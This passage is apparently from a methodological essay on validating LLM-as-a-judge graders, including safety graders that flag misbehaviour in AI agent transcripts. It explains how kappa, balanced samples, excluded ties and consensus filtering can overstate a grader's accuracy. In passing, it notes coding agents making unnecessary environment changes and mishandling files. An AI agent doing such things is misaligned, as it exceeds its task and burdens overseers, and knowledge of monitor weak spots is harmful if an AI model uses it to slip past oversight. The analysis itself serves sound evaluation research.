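Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, this grader's agreement is "substantial" at 50% prevalence, "moderate" at 5% and "slight" at 1%. Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* reproduces the scale alongside two rival scales.

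Kappa can be high for a rare behaviour, but only if the grader's specificity is very high. At 1% prevalence and a sensitivity of 0.90, kappa reaches 0.80 only if the grader wrongly flags no more than about one in 290 good transcripts. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* found a high kappa for a rare positive when it compared medical reminders from a cloud service and a "local expert". For one reminder about a blood-sugar test, kappa was 0.88, although the published figures imply that both sources gave the reminder in only about 3% of cases.

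Errors in the human labels lower kappa further. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, calculated agreement and kappa for two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 against the truth and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of items at every prevalence, but kappa falls from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.25 at 5% and 0.07 at 1%.

### Balancing a sample by the human label

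In a sample with equal numbers of human-labelled positives and negatives, κ = J for any grader, because F is one minus the specificity and M is one minus the sensitivity, which makes the denominator 1 + J + F + M equal to 2. Balancing the sample by the grader's own verdicts gives a different result. A developer who labels 100 bad and 100 good transcripts would report a kappa of 0.80 for the grader in the table, even if the behaviour occurs in 1% of the transcripts it will grade.

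*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a University at Buffalo teaching page, advises researchers planning a reliability study to balance positives and negatives in their sample, because an unbalanced sample lowers kappa. The advice makes sense for comparing raters under the same conditions. But the resulting kappa describes a population in which half the items are positive, and a reader can't convert it to a population with a different share of positives without knowing the sensitivity and specificity separately. The three graders below have the same kappa on a balanced sample.

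| Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa, balanced sample | Kappa at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The last grader is an exception, with a slightly lower kappa in the balanced sample. Balancing a rare behaviour raises kappa only if the odds of the behaviour in the population (positives divided by negatives) are below (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity). For this grader, that limit corresponds to a prevalence of about 2.5%. At a prevalence of 1%, its kappa is 0.46, so balancing would raise it.

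The share of positives can even change which of two graders has the higher kappa. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two graders tested on 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations. Grader A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while grader B caught 47 and raised 69. On those items, kappa is 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B. On a sample that was half violations, it would be 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B.

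Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It ranks judges exactly as Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) does. If the true failure rates of two models differ by some amount, a judge will on average measure J times that difference, so a higher J preserves more of it. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for percent agreement. They did not include kappa in the simulation.

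J is a good guide when violations are common, as they mostly were in the simulation, where models' violation rates were spread evenly between 1% and 50%. But J leaves out the noise that false alarms add to a measured rate. For small differences between models, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to J / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of transcripts the judge flags. When 1% of transcripts contain violations, this quantity is 1.71 for judge A and 1.81 for judge B, so B would be slightly better at telling two models apart despite its lower J.

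### High agreement with a low kappa

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described what they called two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if almost all items belong to one category.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those 53 agreements were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. With the same seven disagreements but the agreements split into 27 yeses and 26 noes, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same label, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. This happened to human annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media.

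Automated graders can run into the same problem when they look for rare misbehaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to check the logs of coding agents for several kinds of violation. On code-generation tasks with GPT-5 in the smolagents framework, the judge flagged file-reading problems in 21.67% of runs and unnecessary changes to the environment in 0.17%. A random sample of 100 such runs would contain about 22 flagged for file reading and most likely none flagged for changing the environment. With none flagged, kappa for the environment check would be zero if a human found any such violation in the sample, and undefined if the human found none.

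The rarity of a behaviour may explain a low kappa arithmetically, but this doesn't show that the judge works. Suppose a human and a judge each flag one item in a sample of 100, but not the same item. They agree on 98% of the items and have a kappa of −0.01. The judge missed the only violation in the sample, and all of the agreement comes from items without one. A near-zero kappa in such a sample mostly means that the sample has too few positives to tell whether the judge can detect them.

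### Graders that flag more or less often than humans

The second paradox is that, at the same percent agreement, kappa can be higher when the two raters differ more in how often they use each label. Gwet illustrates this with two tables of 100 subjects, relabelled here as transcripts judged by a human and a grader.

| | Both flag | Only the human flags | Only the grader flags | Both pass | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
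|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| Second grader | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

The human flags 60 transcripts in both rows. The first grader flags 70 and the second only 30, yet the second has twice the kappa. Raters who flag at very different rates would agree less often by chance, so the formula subtracts less from their observed agreement.

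Gwet considers this order wrong, because the first pair of raters use the labels in much more similar proportions. For graders, the right order depends on the use. The second grader is better for deciding which transcripts are bad, because its flags are correct 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the first, and its J is 0.29 instead of 0.13. But the first grader gives a more accurate failure rate, 70% compared with 30% for the second, when the human figure is 60%.

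Kappa and the accuracy of the estimated failure rate conflict more sharply when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 transcripts are bad and two graders each agree with the human on 80. One flags 10 transcripts, all of them wrongly. It estimates the failure rate correctly at 10%, but its kappa is −0.11. The other flags all 10 bad transcripts and 20 good ones, which gives a kappa of 0.41 even though its estimate of 30% is three times the true rate.

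When positives are rare, kappa also penalises flagging too little more than flagging too much. In the same 100 transcripts, a grader that flags only two of the ten bad ones agrees with the human 92% of the time, and so does a grader that flags all ten bad ones plus eight good ones. Both misstate the failure rate by eight points, but kappa is 0.31 for the first and 0.67 for the second. A developer who tunes a grading prompt to maximise kappa on a rare behaviour may therefore end up with a grader that flags too much.

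A large difference between the human and grader flag rates makes high agreement impossible. If humans flag 10% of transcripts and the grader flags 40%, they disagree on at least 30%, and kappa can't exceed 0.29. A grader that ranks transcripts well may therefore have a low kappa because its threshold is badly placed. Comparing the two flag rates quickly shows whether moving the threshold is worth trying.

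### Statistics proposed in place of kappa

Statisticians have proposed several ways to avoid the paradoxes. The table compares them on the grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and on a useless grader that never flags anything.

| Statistic | 0.90 grader, 50% prevalence | 0.90 grader, 1% prevalence | Never flags, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0 |
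| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for positives and negatives. If a is the number of items that both raters flag, d the number that both pass, and b and c the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, then positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c) and negative agreement is 2d / (2d + b + c). *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends this pair as the most informative summary for doctors. The pair makes it obvious that the grader that never flags anything has failed. But positive agreement equals F1 and depends on prevalence about as strongly as kappa does, so a developer can raise it by balancing the sample.

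Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 that researchers publish two indices next to kappa. The prevalence index is (a − d) / N, where N is the number of items. The bias index is the difference between the two raters' flag rates, (b − c) / N, if b counts the items that only the grader flags. Xie gives the relation as

κ = (2pₒ − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

At a given level of agreement, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it, which accounts for both paradoxes. The bias index is useful by itself because it is the error in the grader's reported failure rate, but it also depends on the sample. The 0.90 grader has a bias index of zero on a balanced sample, where its false alarms and misses cancel out. At 1% prevalence the index is 0.098, and the grader reports a failure rate of 10.8%. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) say in *Observer agreement paradoxes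 in 2x2 tables* that researchers often don't report several indices together.

Byrt and colleagues also proposed the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For two categories it is 2pₒ − 1, which is what kappa would be if both raters used each label half the time. PABAK is therefore only percent agreement on another scale, and a grader can score well on it by passing everything. In the comparison of medical reminders, one reminder had a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.85. The published indices imply that both sources gave this reminder in only about 1% of cases, so nearly all of the agreement came from cases where neither gave it.

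Adjusted kappa has become common in validations of language-model graders. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* uses it, AC1 and percent agreement instead of kappa. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, treats an adjusted kappa of 0.70 or more as strong agreement between judge and human. For a yes-or-no question, that threshold equals 85% agreement, so a judge that always said no would meet it if the true answer was yes in 15% of cases or fewer.

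Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

pₑ = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the average of the two raters' flag rates. This estimate is never above 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes dominant. The reasoning is that raters guess on only some items, and that two competent raters who almost always choose the same label probably aren't guessing much. AC1 gives 0.27 and 0.21 for the two tables that illustrate the second paradox, which is the order Gwet wanted. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did, which is a real advantage in small samples with few positives.

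AC1 does badly on the examples that matter most for a grader of rare behaviour. The two graders that agreed with the human on 80 of 100 transcripts show this, because AC1 is higher for the one that found none of the bad transcripts (0.76) than for the one that found all of them (0.71). Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another statistic, Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to percent agreement when most items fall in one category. That same property makes B higher for the grader that never flags (0.99) than for the useful grader (0.90) at 1% prevalence.

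All these statistics assume something about what raters do when they are unsure. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, divides items into those that a rater classifies systematically and those on which the rater guesses. Kappa measures the systematic share correctly if guesses are positive as often as systematic ratings are, and adjusted kappa does so if guesses are positive half the time. One clinician who read 100 ultrasound scans twice gave the same answer on 88. Kappa was 0.61 and adjusted kappa comes to 0.76, while assuming that a third of guesses are positive gives an estimated systematic share of 0.73.

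Researchers can tell which assumption is right if they have three ratings per item, but not if they have only two. When a pathologist read 70 prostate biopsies three times, a version of kappa gave 0.79, while a model that estimated the guessing rate from the data gave 0.65. The second estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.20, but its model fitted the data significantly better than the model behind kappa.

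### Whether dependence on prevalence is a defect

Some statisticians don't consider kappa's dependence on the share of positives a flaw. Xie, who disagrees, quotes an argument by Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda that a kappa of zero means either that the raters don't detect the differences between patients well or that the patients hardly differ. On this view, kappa is a reliability coefficient like those in psychometrics. If nearly all items are the same, a few errors can outweigh the small amount of real difference between them.

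Vach argued similarly in 2005, distinguishing kappa's dependence on how often the raters use each label from its dependence on the true prevalence. The chance correction is meant to create the first dependence, since 95% agreement means less when both raters pass 95% of items. Vach considered the second negligible. That is fair for moderate prevalences, since the 0.90 grader's kappa stays between 0.72 and 0.80 as prevalence ranges from 20% to 80%, but not for the more extreme prevalences found in many safety evaluations.

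Xie objects that qualified raters who agree on 70, 80 or 90 percent of items must have some reliability, even when one of them uses a single label throughout. This may be reasonable for two doctors whose competence nobody doubts. But a validation study is meant to find out whether a grader is competent, so it can't assume that, and a grader that passes everything should get a kappa of zero. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* makes a better objection, that kappa doesn't answer the question doctors usually ask, which is whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis. Reporting agreement on positives and on negatives answers that directly.

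*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* also points out that kappa depends strongly on prevalence, but argues that this can be useful. Under certain conditions, kappa indicates how much labelling errors weaken the association, measured as an odds ratio, between the label and another variable. Those errors weaken the association more when positives are rare, and kappa's lower value in that case correctly reflects this.

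The defence is convincing when kappa is calculated at the share of positives found where the grader will be used. At 1% prevalence, a kappa of 0.14 correctly reflects that 92% of the flags are false alarms. But if kappa describes a rater and a population together, the sample has to represent that population, so the 0.80 from a balanced sample should not be quoted as a general property of the grader.

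### The gap between agreement and kappa in 21 judges

The largest comparison of percent agreement and kappa for language-model judges, published by Norman and colleagues in June 2026, covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, with 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, every judge's percent agreement was between 33.8 and 41.3 points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched humans on 84.9% of pairs but had a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench.

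Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to agreement by chance. On MT-Bench, chance can explain only part of it. The gap between agreement and kappa always equals

(1 − pₒ) × pₑ / (1 − pₑ).

MT-Bench has three possible labels (A wins, B wins or a tie), which the paper describes as balanced, with a chance agreement of about one third. With 84.9% agreement, kappa should then be about 7.5 points below the agreement rate, but it is 33.8 points below. The gap is probably larger because the two figures cover different items. The exact-match score leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, while the description of kappa mentions no such exclusion. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement on all pairs. Leaving out the ties would then account for roughly 17 points of the gap, and the correction for chance for the other 16.

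Under the formula for kappa, when two raters use the labels at similar rates, chance agreement is lowest with balanced labels, at one half for two labels and one third for three. The paper also says the opposite, that balanced labels raise chance agreement, and uses this to explain why the gap is widest on MT-Bench. RewardBench has a small gap mainly because the judges make few errors on it. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the error rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was wrong on 4.4% of RewardBench pairs, had a gap of 5.9 points.

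A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is also weaker evidence against a judge than it seems. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that humans agreed with one another on 82.7% of MT-Bench judgments but had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. The judges' kappas were similar, ranging from 0.38 to 0.51. People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, so no judge can agree closely with all of them.

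The recommendation to publish kappa alongside raw agreement still holds, because a reader who sees 99% agreement and a kappa of zero knows that something is wrong.

### Why correcting for chance does not correct for sampling

Kappa estimates chance agreement only from the label rates in the validation sample. It doesn't use the label rates in the target population, so it can't correct for a developer's decision to balance the sample.

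Norman and colleagues describe a configuration problem that shows how large the effect can be. RewardBench consists of pairs of answers, one known to be better, and the standard software for this kind of test always puts the better answer in position A. The correct label is then A for every pair, so every judge gets a kappa of 0.000, however accurate it is. When the researchers randomised the positions of the same answers, changing only the balance of the labels, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

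The correction also doesn't account for how difficult the items are. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 in a setting where 5% of transcripts are bad, but a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 on clear cases alone.

| Validation sample | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the population | 89% | 0.34 |
| Balanced by human label | 80% | 0.60 |
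| Balanced, clear cases only | 97% | 0.93 |

Balancing the sample nearly doubles kappa but lowers percent agreement, because this grader is worse at recognising bad transcripts and the sample now contains more of them. Dropping the unclear cases raises both figures. Kappa corrects for chance agreement within each of the three samples, but only the value from the first sample describes how the grader performs in use.

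## Why borderline and disputed items matter

Graders usually make more mistakes on borderline transcripts than on clear ones, so leaving out the borderline ones raises a grader's measured sensitivity and specificity. Balancing the labels alone does not have this effect. Medical researchers call it a spectrum effect when a test looks more or less accurate because the sample contains easier or harder cases.

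Suppose half of the transcripts in a population are bad, and 40% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones are borderline. A grader gives the right verdict on 98% of the clear transcripts and 65% of the borderline ones. Over the whole population, it is right 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 84.8% of the time. A developer who validates it only on the clear transcripts will report 98% accuracy.

| Borderline share of the sample | Sensitivity and specificity | Kappa |
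|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the population | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A sample with too few borderline transcripts overstates a grader's accuracy by the missing share of those transcripts times the gap in accuracy between clear and borderline ones. When borderline transcripts are naturally 40% of the total and the gap is 33 points, a sample with none of them overstates accuracy by about 13 points. A sample with half their natural share still overstates it by 6.6 points.

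The corrections described so far don't remove the inflation. All three samples are half positive, so adjusted kappa and AC1 equal kappa. The range formula also leaves the figure unchanged, because the spread of the verdicts is the same in every sample and u is 1. A developer could apply the formula to the underlying scores instead, but it assumes that the grader's errors are as large in the middle of the scale as at the ends.

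The mistake becomes serious when bad behaviour is rare. If 10% of transcripts are bad, about 84% of those flagged by a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 are bad, compared with about 38% for the grader in the example.

Borderline cases may also be more common among bad transcripts than among good ones, since most ordinary transcripts contain nothing suspicious. If 60% of the bad transcripts and 20% of the good ones are borderline, the same grader has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.91. Testing it only on clear cases then overstates its specificity by 7 points and its sensitivity by 20, so the developer would expect it to miss 2% of bad transcripts when it would actually miss 22%.

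### How large the effect is in medicine

Medical researchers usually measure this kind of distortion with the diagnostic odds ratio,

DOR = (sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) × (specificity / (1 − specificity)).

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A useless test has a ratio of 1. The grader in the example has a ratio of 31 on the whole population and about 2,400 on the clear cases.

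In a case-control study, researchers recruit known patients and, separately, people without the disease. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. They cite a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues (1999), which found that case-control studies overstated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) compared with studies of ordinary clinical patients. A threefold overstatement would make a test with the example grader's true accuracy of 85% look 91% accurate.

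In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise with 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of clinical cohorts, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The same 85% test would appear about 92.5% accurate at the central estimate, and 81% and 97% accurate at the ends of the interval. The data are therefore compatible with comparisons of extreme cases slightly understating a test's accuracy, having no effect on it, or greatly overstating it.

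The interval is so wide because only five studies used this design, and they came from two meta-analyses with very different results. The overstatement was severe for a test for gram-negative bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The interval is also wider because Rutjes and colleagues let the effect of a design flaw vary from test to test, while Lijmer's team assumed it was the same for every test.

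For case-control studies without the extreme contrast, Rutjes and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.1 (interval 0.4 to 3.4). This is consistent with extreme cases distorting results more than separate recruitment does, but the intervals overlap too much to settle it. The evidence is firmer for a milder kind of selection, in which studies did not enrol every eligible patient in turn. Their odds ratios were 1.5 times as high as those of studies that did (interval 1.0 to 2.1).

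Individual tests can show larger differences. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which emergency doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. The study enrolled patients consecutively and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies without consecutive enrolment reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%, possibly because they left out complicated or ambiguous cases.

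The mechanism applies to automated graders, but developers can't assume the effect is the same size as in medicine. The worked example implies a 77-fold overstatement of the odds ratio, far above either medical average, because it removes every borderline case and assumes that the grader performs very poorly on them. To check whether that assumption is realistic for a given grader, a developer needs labels on borderline transcripts.

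Pavlou and colleagues note that some researchers prefer "spectrum effect" to the older term "spectrum bias", because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Similarly, 98% correctly describes the example grader's performance on clear cases. Developers of medical AI still often begin with case-control data because it is convenient. A close equivalent in alignment work is testing a grader on transcripts from deliberately misaligned models, as with Bloom.

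### Graders on ambiguous material

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models the correct answers to very hard exam questions and had them judge whether 600 responses were correct. Varying the prompt and the reasoning effort produced 60 judges, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 responses. On another 47, fewer than 90% of the judges agreed, and the published figures imply that their average accuracy on these was at most 82%.

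Swapping one model for another changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 points over all 600 answers, but by 12.7 points on the 47 ambiguous ones. Leaving out those 47 would barely raise the average accuracy, since they are only 8% of the set, but it would hide much of the difference between the models. However, the result is partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' own disagreement to decide which answers were ambiguous, and took the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the judges agreed.

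Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used human labels to define ambiguity. They used ASSEBench, a collection of records of AI agents' actions. People labelled each record twice, once by a strict standard of safety and once by a lenient one, and the two labels differ for about 10% of the records. When the researchers reworded the judges' safety policy without changing its meaning, up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped beyond the normal variation between runs.

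Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all the flips in the experiment happened on clear records after a rewording that kept the meaning, so a sample of clear cases would have revealed part of the instability.

Difficulty also varies with the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer who searches for blatant failures will probably find more violence than bad investment advice, and so validate the grader on the subjects it handles best.

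### What happened to the ties in MT-Bench

An early and influential result has a similar gap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between two chatbot answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures exclude ties. The paper also reports figures that include ties, shown here for the first turn of each conversation.

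| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% of 1,343 votes | 63% of 721 votes |
| Without ties | 85% of 859 votes | 81% of 479 votes |

The paper counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. The 85% agreement figure therefore excludes comparisons on which GPT-4 contradicted itself and those that either GPT-4 or the human judge considered too close to call. The published percentages imply that agreement on the 484 excluded votes was about 32%, roughly what guessing among three options would give.

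Removing ties also raises chance agreement from a third to a half, but this explains only part of the rise in observed agreement. After correcting for chance, as kappa does, agreement still rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

The comparison between GPT-4 and humans remains fairly reliable when ties are left out, because both figures rose by similar amounts. Comparisons between AI judges become less reliable. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time with ties and 87% without, while Claude agreed 53% and 84% of the time. GPT-4's lead shrank from 11 points to 3 because Claude's verdicts included more ties and contradictions, all of which were excluded.

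Even without ties, agreement was higher when the answers were likely to differ more, rising from 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different win rates.

Excluding ties raises measured agreement less when the judge rarely calls them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It picked the same winner as the human 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times, so the two agreed on about 68% of the comparisons in which both chose a winner. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's in the 2023 paper because the data differ, but GPT-4.1 picked a winner in many close cases of the kind that GPT-4 could call ties and so have excluded.

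Medical researchers face the same choice when a scan is unreadable. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a cautious rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an unreadable scan as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if not. In a meta-analysis of heart scans, this rule gave an area under the curve (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the other methods. A developer could apply the same rule to a grader that answers "unclear" or changes its verdict between runs.

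### Keeping only the items on which people agree

When several people label each item, a developer can also drop the items on which they disagree. This practice, called consensus filtering, produces figures that are easy to misread. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, two human coders gave the same label 77.5% of the time. Where they agreed, the AI judge matched them 84% to 96% of the time on most labels, but only 44.9% of the time on a label with four categories. The paper also reports the judge's agreement with a human without this filter, so readers can compare the filtered and unfiltered figures.

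An example shows how large that difference can be. Suppose two people give the same yes-or-no label to 77.5% of items, and a judge matches them on 90% of those items. Where the two people disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the judge agrees with a randomly chosen person half the time. Its overall agreement with a randomly chosen person is then 81%.

Consensus filtering often amounts to extreme-case sampling. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that people who rated summaries from 1 to 5 were more consistent when they gave a 1 or a 5. When the median rating was 2, 3 or 4, only about 60% of individual ratings matched it. Keeping only the unanimous items therefore removes many of those with middle ratings, even if the developer never looks at the scores.

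Elangovan and colleagues also sorted items by how many of each item's human labels agreed. The table gives their results for Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Five people labelled each pair. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Human agreement | Share of pairs | Judge matches human majority | Alpha, judge and human majority | Alpha, among humans |
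|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| All five agree | 58% | 89% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

A developer who kept only the unanimous pairs would report 89% agreement instead of 82%. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the figure would be 80% instead of 76%. These gains are smaller than in the worked example because the judge also made many mistakes on pairs that people found clear.

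By alpha, the judge seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with one another over all pairs. It falls well short on the unanimous pairs, so its apparent success comes from the disputed ones. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third label can't make the agreement any worse. Elangovan and colleagues showed with simulated labels that even a random labeller can appear to match or beat humans when enough items are in dispute.

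Low agreement among human annotators can undermine tests of whether a judge could replace one of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes such a test, found that a judge giving random answers sometimes passed when human agreement was below about 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

### Comparing judges with people on disputed items

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined how much of a judge's apparent advantage on disputed items is real. They reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering, each with the judge that the original researchers had found best:

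- 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, with three ratings each for content, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes in code). Six people rated how well each message says what changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated for readability. The judge was Mistral Large.

The researchers divided the items into high-, partial- and low-consensus groups. For summaries and commit messages, high consensus meant that everyone gave the same rating. Readability had nine student raters, who almost never all agreed, so high consensus there meant that at least five ratings matched the median. The low-consensus group contained only 3% to 12% of the summaries, depending on the criterion and language, but 45% to 50% of the commit messages.

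The usual comparison gives the judge an easier target than it gives the humans. Researchers compare the judge with the median of the panel's ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but they compare each human with other individuals. He et al. instead compared each person with the median of the others, which raised human agreement on readability from 0.23 to 0.40. Mistral Large, at 0.28, had seemed better than the students under the usual comparison but fell below them under this one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

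All figures in the next table are alphas, and the human ones use the matched baseline.

| Ratings | Judge, all | Human, all | Judge, high consensus | Human, high consensus | Judge, low consensus | Human, low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Commit message, what changed | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
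| Commit message, why | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.08 | −0.40 |

Overall, the judges scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, including the four not shown. But GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43 on the content of disputed summaries in both languages.

He and his colleagues then had one of the three human raters play the judge, and counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed about it. They repeated this with each rater as the judge and averaged the results. The human judge beat the remaining panel by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested on the same summaries against the same pairs of raters, beat them by only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python.

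The third rater, a human, was no more skilled than the two panel members. The researchers had selected summaries on which the panel members disagreed, without considering the third rater's opinion, so the panel members' agreement with each other was low. A model's lead is not evidence that it judges disputed items better than people do if an ordinary human would have the same lead.

The commit messages had enough raters to use three people's ratings to determine which messages were disputed and the other three's as the human comparison. On disputed ratings of why a change was made, GPT-4 led by 0.24 in the usual comparison. Its lead fell to 0.06 with the matched baseline and to 0.03 with the two groups of raters separated. When He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of medians, it kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07.

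The same problem affects unanimous items in the opposite direction. The way the researchers chose those items guarantees human agreement of 1.00. When the held-out person's rating was not used to decide which messages were unanimous, human agreement fell to 0.93 on "what changed" and 0.76 on "why". GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower. For readability, Mistral Large's shortfall in the high-consensus group fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

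The judge's 0.37 against the humans' 0.04 on the most disputed pairs in the earlier MNLI results therefore does not show better judgement. Selection may also explain part of the judge's shortfall on the unanimous pairs. Elangovan and colleagues' main recommendation, to report agreement separately for clear and disputed items, still holds, but each group needs a human comparison that the selection hasn't distorted.

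He and colleagues' results also show that consensus filtering doesn't always raise alpha. GPT-4's alpha for what changed rises from 0.41 on all messages to 0.87 on the unanimous ones, but its alpha for why it changed falls from 0.75 to 0.58. Like kappa, alpha can be low when most ratings are alike, and He and colleagues attribute the low alphas of newer judges on the same messages to skewed ratings. Filtering may therefore not raise the alpha a developer reports, even if percent agreement rises.

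Newer judges did no better overall. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several model-generated ratings, and each beat the original judge on at most four of the nine overall comparisons. The combined systems did score above the human figure on readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46 against 0.40. These ratings all concern software quality, and some disputed groups are tiny (only nine pieces of code for readability), so the gaps may differ in size in safety evaluations. But the two flaws in the comparison, an easier target and selection by disagreement, can arise wherever a panel labels the items.

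For readers who want a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and R the same distance for a random rating. The item's weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, and

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C).

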